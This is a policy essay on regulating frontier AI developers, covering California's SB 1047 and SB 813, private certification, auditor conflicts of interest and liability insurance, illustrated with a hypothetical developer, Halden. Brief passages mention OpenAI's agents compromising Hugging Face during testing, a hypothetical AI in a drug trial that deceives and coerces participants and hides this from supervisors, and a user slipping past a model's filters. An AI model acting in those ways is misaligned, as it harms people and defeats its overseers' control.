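In 2024, Schuett and colleagues proposed starting with principles and moving toward rules. Their plan would still give the regulator considerable discretion at first. The law might begin by requiring only that frontier systems be safe and secure, and a later rule might specify the exact protocol for testing a model. Requirements could become precise at different times, and governments could write some rules immediately where they knew enough.

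Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators and outside experts to watch developers closely, because developers' incentives differ from the public's. They also assumed that regulators' limited expertise and information made it hard, for now, to write good rules.

The plan would be hard for an inexperienced regulator to carry out. A regulator who doesn't know enough to write a good testing rule may also not notice that Halden's tests are poor, especially when Halden's engineers are the ones explaining them. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator wants. OpenAI probably can, but a new company with one model and a year's funding may not be able to, which brings back the worry about incumbents.

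Regulating by broad principles gives officials the most discretion at the beginning, before courts have decided any cases or anyone knows how the agency behaves. Officials may be reluctant to give up that discretion later. A legislature could reduce this risk by giving the agency weaker powers at first. A vague standard does limited damage if the agency can only demand information and publish criticism, but it may do a lot if the agency can refuse a license. A legislature can accept the argument for broad principles without also requiring prior approval, although a government that waits for precise rules before it can block a model may wait too long.

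### How SB 1047 lost its regulator

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. By the summer it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They would have judged that risk themselves, without needing a state license. The bill's drafts differed mainly in who would supervise developers.

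The early version of California's SB 1047 analyzed by the Senate Judiciary Committee would have created a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The Division would review developers' annual certifications, advise the attorney general on violations and issue standards to prevent unreasonable risks. An analysis for the State Assembly then proposed moving the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and letting the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. By July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill would also have let the Division make rules to prevent unreasonable risks and advise the governor on AI incidents that might justify a state of emergency.

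One draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) came close to requiring prior approval. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The July 3 amendments replaced the certificate with an annual audit, which could expose a violation but would not delay a release.

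Wiener amended the bill again in August, and the version the California Legislature passed, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no Frontier Model Division.

| | July 3 draft | Bill as passed in August |
|---|---|---|
| State bodies | Frontier Model Division, supervised by the Board of Frontier Models | The board and the existing Government Operations Agency |
| Who updates the computing threshold | The Division | The agency, with the board's approval |
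| Compliance reports | Certification to the Division under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general |
| Safety plan | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy published; attorney general can see the full text |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Minimum cost for a fine-tuned model to be covered | None | $10 million |

In both versions, officials could change the computing threshold for newly trained models but could not extend the law to models that cost less than $100 million to train. The August bill also moved supervision from a specialist agency to the attorney general, who would have had to sue a developer and persuade a judge. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists another concession, a limit on civil penalties for violations that did no harm.

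These changes protected developers from an agency that might keep adding rules, but left the state with fewer specialists to read the safety plans. The state still had some discretion, because "unreasonable risk" is a broad principle and California's attorney general is an elected politician who can choose which companies to sue. Halden would still have been better off than under a licensing law, because it could release H4 if the state did nothing, whereas a licensing agency can block a model by not answering. The MONITOR Act, before Congress at the end of 2026, would require that kind of approval.

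Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

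## Private certification in exchange for liability protection, 2025

SB 1047 relied on judges and juries to decide whether a developer had taken enough care. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, objected that this would make them settle technical questions on which the leading experts disagreed. After the veto, Ball (2025) proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers could volunteer for oversight by government-licensed private bodies and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. Ball took much of this from Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, but made oversight optional, whereas they would require every developer to buy it.

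### The terms of the trade

A legislature would first create a commission to license the private bodies. In a federal version, some seats would belong to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress and the president would fill the others. Applicants for a license would need to be technically and legally credible and independent of the AI industry. Each licensed body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that wanted a certificate would choose one of these bodies, which would audit it every year against its published standards.

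A certified developer would get a safe harbor from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The safe harbor would not cover violations of statutes, such as consumer protection laws, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so a certificate would probably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the breach.

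In a shorter version for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball proposed protecting developers from all tort liability in the state. The paper is more cautious and also considers weaker protection. Full protection might apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above it, the protection might end, or a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise. Without a threshold, developers would have the same protection however much harm an incident caused. But Ball expected some developers to stay out of the scheme if the protection became too weak.

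The private body could revoke the certificate of a developer that broke its standards. The commission could revoke the license of a private body that had been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, and all of that body's clients would then lose their protection. Ball meant this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. In his example, a lax body lets one developer skip an expensive security fix, and attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. The body loses its license. A competitor that used the same body and did nothing wrong can find a new one, but the careless developer may struggle to find one that will take the risk.

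### One lawsuit with and without a certificate

Suppose Halden has released H4 and a customer gets around its filters with a trick that researchers already know about. The customer uses H4 to break into a hospital's network. The hospital closes for nine days, loses $40 million and cannot find the attacker, so it sues Halden for negligence.

If Halden has no certificate, the hospital must prove that Halden owed it a duty of care, that Halden took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. The hospital's expert testifies that Halden could have blocked the trick. Halden's expert replies that doing so would have made H4 much more expensive to run. No precedent resolves the dispute, so a jury decides it unless the two sides settle first. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Ball points out, so other developers seldom learn from them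 what the law requires.

If Halden does have a certificate, it shows the judge, and the claim fails unless the hospital can prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. Evidence that Halden had hidden the trick from its auditors might be enough. Otherwise the hospital bears the loss. Ball hopes the auditors would have prevented the break-in by making Halden block the trick before anyone used it. If they knew about the trick and let it pass, the commission could revoke their license, but that wouldn't compensate the hospital.

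### Ball's case against courts and agencies

Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to deal with misuse of a technology as basic as electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company when a customer uses the phone for fraud. Liability also depends on what a company could have foreseen, and almost any human activity is a foreseeable use of a machine with general intelligence. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on one of Anthropic's models. If a business had harmed someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. By Ball's figures, only about half the money courts award in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. He also argued in Hyperdimensional that a developer that discovers an unlikely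 but terrible risk may keep quiet so it can later claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

The comparison with phone companies has weaknesses. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, and they cannot opt out of their regulation. A developer can also do more than a phone company to prevent misuse, and the safeguards Ball wants from developers include monitoring for illegal requests. The vaccine program supports the case for compensating victims outside the courts, but Ball's proposal has no fund for people like the hospital's owners.

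Ball also distrusted a central regulator. He thought AI companies might capture it, but so might doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professionals whose work AI threatens. They could lobby for rules that make AI less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. Ball thought Congress might underfund the regulator, too. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has too little funding and outdated computer systems, despite bipartisan support. Like Clark and Hadfield, he expected private bodies to have more money and better technology than a government regulator, and he expected companies to trust them with more information.

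Ball's commission would have few ways to hurt a company it disliked. He would limit its review of applicants to their technical ability and deny it broad power to make rules. If it revoked the license of Halden's certifier out of spite, Halden would lose its protection from lawsuits but could keep selling H4 and look for another certifier. A secretary who can refuse a release could hurt Halden far more. Abuse would still be possible, because "negligent" is a broad principle, the president would choose some of the commissioners, and Ball describes no appeal. If H4 were really dangerous, the commission would also be unable to stop Halden from releasing it without a certificate.

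### SB 813 loses its safe harbor

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, though Ball said he had no role in drafting any legislation. The bill called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" and had the attorney general designate them for three years at a time. Each applicant would write its own plan for certifying AI, which the attorney general could accept or reject but not change. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom thought that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

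The March 2025 version protected more parties than Ball's paper proposed. To win a claim for injury or property damage involving a certified model or application, a plaintiff would have to prove intentional misconduct by its developer or by the business that used it, whichever was being sued. The committee's analysts imagined a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the software's developer liable. Businesses would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because what they knew might help to prove intent.

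The analysts mainly objected that a certificate would remove the financial reason to keep improving safety. A company that can be sued for negligence has to think about new risks for as long as its product is in use, whereas a certified company only has to do what its certifier requires. Ball's yearly audits partly address this. If researchers discover a new trick in February, Halden might not have to deal with it until the next audit, although Ball hoped that private bodies would use AI to monitor companies between audits.

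Opponents disagreed about how much discretion the attorney general should have. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted objective criteria in place of phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk". A coalition of advocacy groups also thought the criteria too vague, but complained that the attorney general would have too little freedom to revoke a designation. An organization could depart from its plan without losing its designation, unless it did so systematically. The attorney general also seemed to be required to designate at least one organization, even if no applicant was good enough.

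In April McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. The attorney general would also set minimum requirements for the private bodies' plans and write rules on conflicts of interest. This version might not have reduced litigation much. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that the presumption could encourage some people to sue and make trials more complex. The committee held the bill back on May 23, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

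McNerney revived the bill in January 2026. A new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called "independent verification organizations". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) does not list the earlier presumption among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill from the beginning, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

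Much of the debate that summer was about the commission, which would write safety standards itself under the June version of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports two complaints about its power. The Chamber of Commerce feared that the commission's standards would work like regulations without the usual public comment and judicial review. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the commission's members so that the governor would not dominate it. McNerney gave the leaders of each chamber one appointment, but later amendments removed the commission.

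Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives an existing state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate verification organizations and when to suspend them. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it has had an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The hospital's chances would change with each version:

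| Version | Effect on the hospital's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Ball's paper | The hospital loses unless Halden was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The hospital loses unless Halden's misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The court presumes that Halden took reasonable care, and the hospital can offer evidence against this |
| SB 813, as signed | The court can consider Halden's audit along with the other evidence |

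The final version gives developers very little, because California removed the part of Ball's trade that worried victims' lawyers, which was also the main reason for developers to join. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the safe harbor partly because courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The signed law allows much the same thing, so Halden would gain little in court by paying for an audit. It might still want one to reassure customers.

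### Virginia, Connecticut and Ohio

Other states have taken up the idea, mostly in cautious forms. In April 2026 Virginia told a legislative commission to study verification organizations, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the model. Connecticut went further in May, creating a pilot program in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organizations to verify AI models. Companies that pass will get what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which seems closer to California's final version than to a safe harbor. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent, so Connecticut may produce the first real evidence about whether developers will volunteer for verification.

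An Ohio bill would have the attorney general license verification organizations with help from an advisory council, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628*. It went to a state House committee.

### Developers with little to fear from lawsuits

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, criticized parts of the proposal in comments on a copy of Ball's essay, and Ball replied to some of them. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage found much in the plan appealing and thought it might survive in the political climate of the time. The two did not reach a conclusion, and Brundage was not sure that he still agreed with all of his comments.

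In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht shared Ball's preference for private oversight but doubted that the threat of lawsuits would influence a developer that believed it was about to change the world. Such a developer might expect the courts to matter much less afterwards, and so have no use for a certificate. Leicht thought these cases would be rare but would produce many of the worst outcomes. A government could be given the power to stop a release, while a private body could only withhold its certificate.

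The government would therefore need its own experts, and they would have to study ordinary commercial models to be able to recognize a more dangerous one. That would duplicate much of the private bodies' work. Leicht worried that legislators would not pay for it once private bodies were handling everyday problems, and that the government would lose its expertise before needing it. This seems the most serious objection to the 2025 proposal, because it applies even if the private bodies do their job well.

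National security could undermine the plan in another way. Officials might exempt models that a developer builds with the government, on the grounds that private auditors can't be trusted with secrets. Favored companies would then escape oversight that their competitors still faced. Or officials might require auditors to meet expensive security standards, which would keep new ones out and let the government choose which ones survive. Ball's commission was supposed to have narrow powers, but decisions about secrecy could restore much of the government's discretion.

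Leicht also noticed that the plan depends on tort law staying unpredictable. If a legislature made liability more predictable, developers would have less reason to seek protection from it, so supporters of certification would have a reason to oppose reform. Ball answered in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht replied that the proposal keeps such liability as a threat to AI developers and leaves companies with other new technologies exposed to it. Few developers would seek certification, however, if courts came to treat them as they treat phone companies, because the safe harbor would then protect them from claims that would have failed anyway.

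### Auditing the whole company

By June 2026, Ball had worked in the White House and was about to join OpenAI. The US government was restricting new models without published criteria, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* restated his proposal for these conditions. A federal agency or a council of appointed officials would license private auditors to examine each AI company as a whole, including whether it follows its own frontier AI framework and how it uses its models internally to build more powerful ones. Different auditors might specialize in cyberattacks, biological risks and internal AI research.

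Ball had preferred regulating companies to regulating models since 2025, when he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in their Carnegie Endowment paper. In his own paper that year, Ball pointed out that developers change their models almost every week. Many computing thresholds had also missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training that came after the main run. He also raised the possibility that models will one day learn continuously, and in 2026 he added that they may differ from one user to the next. A certificate for H4 would soon be out of date and would not cover H5, which Halden may be using in its own laboratory long before release, whereas an audit of Halden would cover both models.

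By contrast, the April 2025 amendments to SB 813 specified that certificates were for models and applications, not companies, and required each private body to decide which updates needed a new certificate. Customers learn more about the product they are buying from this kind of certificate. Auditors of a company may find good management and still miss a dangerous model, and a rule that covers only the largest companies will miss dangerous models from small ones.

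The obvious criticism of the restated plan is that developers would write the standard they are audited against. Ball called this legitimate, but replied that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are in the best position to try, and that there is little time. After a few years, the auditors or a government agency might write a common standard, and Ball had no preference between them. Until then, an auditor could catch Halden skipping a test that its framework promised, but might have little basis for objecting if the framework never mentioned hacking. Halden would at least know what the auditor was looking for, and a hostile official could not invent a new requirement during an audit.

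Ball argued that national security agencies should keep testing models and help developers with threats such as foreign hackers, but leave regulation to others. He did not explain how to stop the government from exempting favored developers on security grounds.

The 2026 version depends less on the threat of lawsuits. A certificate might still bring a liability safe harbor, but the government could instead buy only from certified companies, or bar the largest developers from operating without a certificate. Ball also expected insurers and large corporate customers to avoid uncertified companies. Making certification mandatory would address the case Leicht raised of a developer that sees no reason to join. The discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published that month would have made such audits compulsory.

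The choice of reward also determines how much harm an official could do by misusing the power to license auditors. With a safe harbor, an official who shut down Halden's auditor would expose Halden to lawsuits, and with a purchasing rule Halden would lose its government contracts. If Halden needed a certificate to operate and no other auditor would accept it as a client, the official could put it out of business. A compulsory certificate is a form of prior approval even when a private auditor issues it, so Halden would need the same deadlines, written reasons and right of appeal as it would with a government licensor.

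## Who chooses and pays the verifier, 2025 to 2026

If a developer picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made this conflict of interest the center of his July 2026 essay on referees, which the newsletter AI Frontiers published and LawAI republished. Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House that month, would typically let developers select and pay their verifiers.

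Clark and Hadfield answered that the government can revoke a lenient regulator's license. Weil replies that the government would then need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies, and that a government with both would have little reason to hand over the work. Supporters of private verification also cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier whose mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil thinks this precedent favors a different design. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and they lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay today, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want strict tests. The hospital that H4 shut down was not Halden's customer, so it could not press for strict tests through what it bought.

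A member of Fathom's staff defended the model in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that developers assess themselves under state transparency laws, while a verifier would run something like an independent crash test. Weil also uses car safety ratings in his essay, to argue for insurance. American car insurers pay when a car hits a pedestrian, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting them.

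### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred that auditors often skipped some measurements.

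They ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
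- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent were. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

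The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the cut at 28 percent. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when it exceeded the limit tenfold, but seldom did so for small violations, so accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

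In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials have any discretion over who audits which plant.

### From factories to frontier models

A legislature could copy the first two changes fairly easily. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and a public lottery would assign the auditors. This would prevent Halden from dismissing a strict auditor and the secretary from sending a hostile one. But officials would still decide who may enter the lottery and how much auditors earn. Halden would also lose a protection it had in Clark and Hadfield's market, where it could leave a private regulator that had come under political pressure.

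Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat the engineers remeasured the same chimneys and drains and compared the results with a numerical limit. A second team could likewise rerun the pathogen test on which H4 scored 6 percent, and a very different score would expose a careless auditor. But two honest teams might disagree about whether Halden's filters are good enough. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the back-checkers, they might try to guess the back-checkers' opinion instead of forming their own.

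The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. A lottery among three auditors and five developers would soon repeat the same pairings, and an auditor might go easy on a company that could later hire the auditor's staff. Auditors would also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have a lot to learn about a client. That seems right for frontier AI, but it gives the two sides more time to become friendly.

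Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the back-checkers might collude with the auditors. They also cannot say how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they did not randomize the bonus. A legislature that adopted central payment without the back-checks could not count on the same improvement.

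A companion study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), gives a reason to keep some discretion. It reports an experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections at some Indian plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The extra visits achieved little, because they found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen. In the paper's simulations, inspections that officials targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. For frontier AI, this suggests choosing Halden's auditor by lottery but letting the auditor decide where in the company to look.

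### Bond ratings before 2008

In 2010 Senator Carl Levin compared credit rating agencies to referees paid by one of the teams. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, said that 93 percent of the top-rated subprime securities issued in 2006, and 91 percent of those issued in 2007, had since fallen to junk status. His investigators found an email in which an analyst at Standard & Poor's (S&P) complained about having to "massage" the numbers to protect market share. Bankers who disliked an analyst's questions sometimes pushed to have the analyst removed.

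Rusch recounts in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that the commission that investigated the crisis called the agencies' failures "essential cogs" in the destruction, though four of its members dissented from the report. The agencies had problems besides the source of their fees. Levin noted that they had almost no data on how the new, riskier mortgages would perform and made assumptions that turned out to be wrong. According to Insurance Journal (2011), S&P argued that its downgrades reflected an unprecedented decline in credit quality and did not cause it.

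An older episode isolates the effect of payment better. S&P began charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after its competitor Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

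That is a modest effect, and researchers disagree about what it means. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors, so some of the higher ratings may have been better informed. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that ratings can also lean toward the interests of investors who pay for them, although sophisticated investors in the rated company can limit the bias. Payment by the rated company probably does the most harm when fees are very large and raters have little data, both of which are likely in frontier AI.

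Insurance Journal reported that Congress considered radical changes to the rating agencies after the financial crisis but left them out of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law. A legislature that initially lets AI developers choose their verifiers may find that equally hard to change later. Letting firms choose their overseers can also weaken public supervision. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed the government for letting financial firms choose among public regulators, which it said produced "a race to the weakest supervisor".

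### Insurance in place of certificates

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. An insurer pays for harm its client causes, up to a limit. It loses money on claims if it charges too little for the risk, and loses the client to a competitor if it charges too much. The insurer could employ the same specialists as a verification organization, or hire an independent firm to test the models.

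The policy would set rules for Halden. The insurer might require Halden to block any known trick within thirty days, and could refuse to continue the cover if it did not. Under the plan in LawAI's essay, a policy would last a year and cover everything the developer does, so it would apply to H5 in the laboratory as well as H4 on the market. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, would make the insurer reassess the risk. Insurers have long inspected boilers and set conditions for aircraft and pilots in a similar way.

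The government would decide how much insurance a developer must carry and check that insurers can pay and treat clients properly. Weil says neither task requires officials to judge which models are safe, but this seems too optimistic. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), which announces a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and somebody has to measure those capabilities. A secretary who could set the amount freely might demand $500 billion of cover for H4, which would in effect be a ban. A legislature could prevent this by putting the amounts and the tests that trigger them into the statute.

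Developers would still need a kind of permission under the proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024). A company that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy its system. Weil admits that this is a hybrid of liability and advance regulation. An insurer could turn Halden down without following any public procedure. Halden's protection would be competition among insurers, which would be weak if only two of them covered frontier AI.

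### A premium for H4

Suppose the law requires Halden to carry $2 billion of insurance, and courts would hold it liable for all the harm in this table. The numbers are invented.

| Event in the coming year | Chance | Total harm | Insurer pays | Insurer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at one hospital | 4% | $50 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| Attack on many companies | 1% | $500 million | $500 million | $5 million |
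| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $2 billion | $2 million |

The insurer expects to pay an average of $9 million a year. It adds 50% for expenses, profit and possible errors in its estimates, and charges $13.5 million. It offers Halden a discount for monitoring users more closely, which would halve the chance of the first two events. The insurer's expected cost would fall to $5.5 million and the premium to $8.25 million. If the monitoring costs $3 million a year, Halden saves $2.25 million a year by doing it, and no official has to order it.

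If the real chance of an attack on many companies were 3 percent, the insurer's mistake would cost it an extra $10 million a year on average, more than double its margin. A verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee, at least until someone noticed, and a law that gave verifiers immunity from lawsuits would further reduce what it could lose.

Now suppose another safeguard also costs $3 million, but halves the chance of a catastrophe and does nothing else. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But the insurer never pays more than $2 billion, so its expected cost would fall by $1 million and the premium by $1.5 million. Halden would lose money by adopting the safeguard. LawAI's essay accepts this limit and says that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

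### Weil's case for tort law

Insurance gives developers little reason to be careful unless courts would make them pay for the harm they cause. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful. The law already treats some unusually dangerous activities this way. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The hospital would then have to show that H4 caused its loss, but the two experts would not need to argue about which filters are reasonable. Halden would also have a reason to look for safety measures that nobody in the industry uses yet, whereas negligence law mostly requires it to adopt established ones.

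Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, however, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, and proposes making developers pay for near misses. In its 2024 example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's own loss) of $20 million each. Such damages could give Halden a reason to buy the safeguard that its insurer barely rewards.

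Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives and fear that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil argues that a regulator also has to estimate the risk of catastrophe, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier and with less information than a jury that has seen how a system failed. Under strict liability, nobody in government would have to approve H4 before its release, so a secretary with a grudge could not stop it. The company would answer to a court, but only after someone had been hurt.

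Juries would instead make this judgment, with wide discretion. If the jury in the drug case had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could reliably distinguish between the two estimates. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the victims' losses, and Weil's award is 200 times the losses. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules but would prefer that a legislature do so in advance, because developers will only take more care if they expect to pay.

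Near misses may also be too rare to frighten anyone. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to reduce the underlying catastrophic risk. Liability would also do little about foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts, or about AI that a government had nationalized. If a company published a model's weights and its competitors cut corners to catch up, Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold the company responsible for its competitors' accidents.

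### Losses beyond any policy

COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, according to the estimate in LawAI's essay. The federal program that shares the cost of terrorist attacks with insurers caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. An AI catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic would bankrupt the developer and its insurer, and both know this when they agree on the premium.

Having money at stake does not guarantee good judgment either. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 because of derivatives tied to mortgage securities, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that its senior managers did not know the terms or risks of those derivatives. A government that relied on AI insurers would need to check that they had enough capital to pay several large claims at once, since one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of companies on the same day.

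Scarce data makes this harder. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any record of satellite losses existed, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. An insurer with little data can charge more for the uncertainty, which rewards developers that let outsiders examine their systems. Charging more is a good solution for break-ins and software failures, where claims will accumulate quickly. For a biological attack, insurers might collect premiums for twenty years without learning whether they had charged enough.

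Damages are also a weak deterrent when the harm is death. If a court awarded $10 million for each life, the 50 deaths that could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 would cost $500 million, in an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing. A developer could decide that the risk was worth taking, and its insurer might agree. Paying the families could not undo the deaths, and this remains the best argument for letting someone stop a dangerous release beforehand.

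LawAI's essay proposes several additions, including making every frontier developer owe a share of the damages for a catastrophe that any of them caused. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for nuclear reactors. Shared liability would give developers a reason to watch one another. Weil rejected the act as a model for AI in 2024 because it also caps what the industry must pay, but the newer essay borrows only the shared payments. Established developers might use the shared risk as an argument for keeping newcomers out.

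The government could also cover part of the losses above what insurers can bear. Victims would be more likely to get paid, but developers would have less incentive to prevent those losses unless they were charged for the government's share. Weil would also require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, so that an insurer could not ignore risks it would never have to pay for.

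Weil argues that many precautions reduce ordinary losses as well as catastrophic ones, and cites OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, where better containment would have helped with both. For the dangers that premiums still do not reflect, Weil recommends "targeted public oversight" but does not specify who would exercise it or whether they could block a release. If they could, Halden would again need an official's permission for its most dangerous models, and the statute would have to specify the grounds for refusal.

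## Disclosure laws and written standards without prior approval, 2025 to 2026

Three US states regulate frontier developers without deciding which models they may release. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish most of it and report serious incidents. If Halden's revenue passed $500 million last year, it would have to do all of this for H4, but it could still release the model on March 1 without asking for permission. The European Union also lets developers release models without permission, though its officials can restrict a model afterwards.

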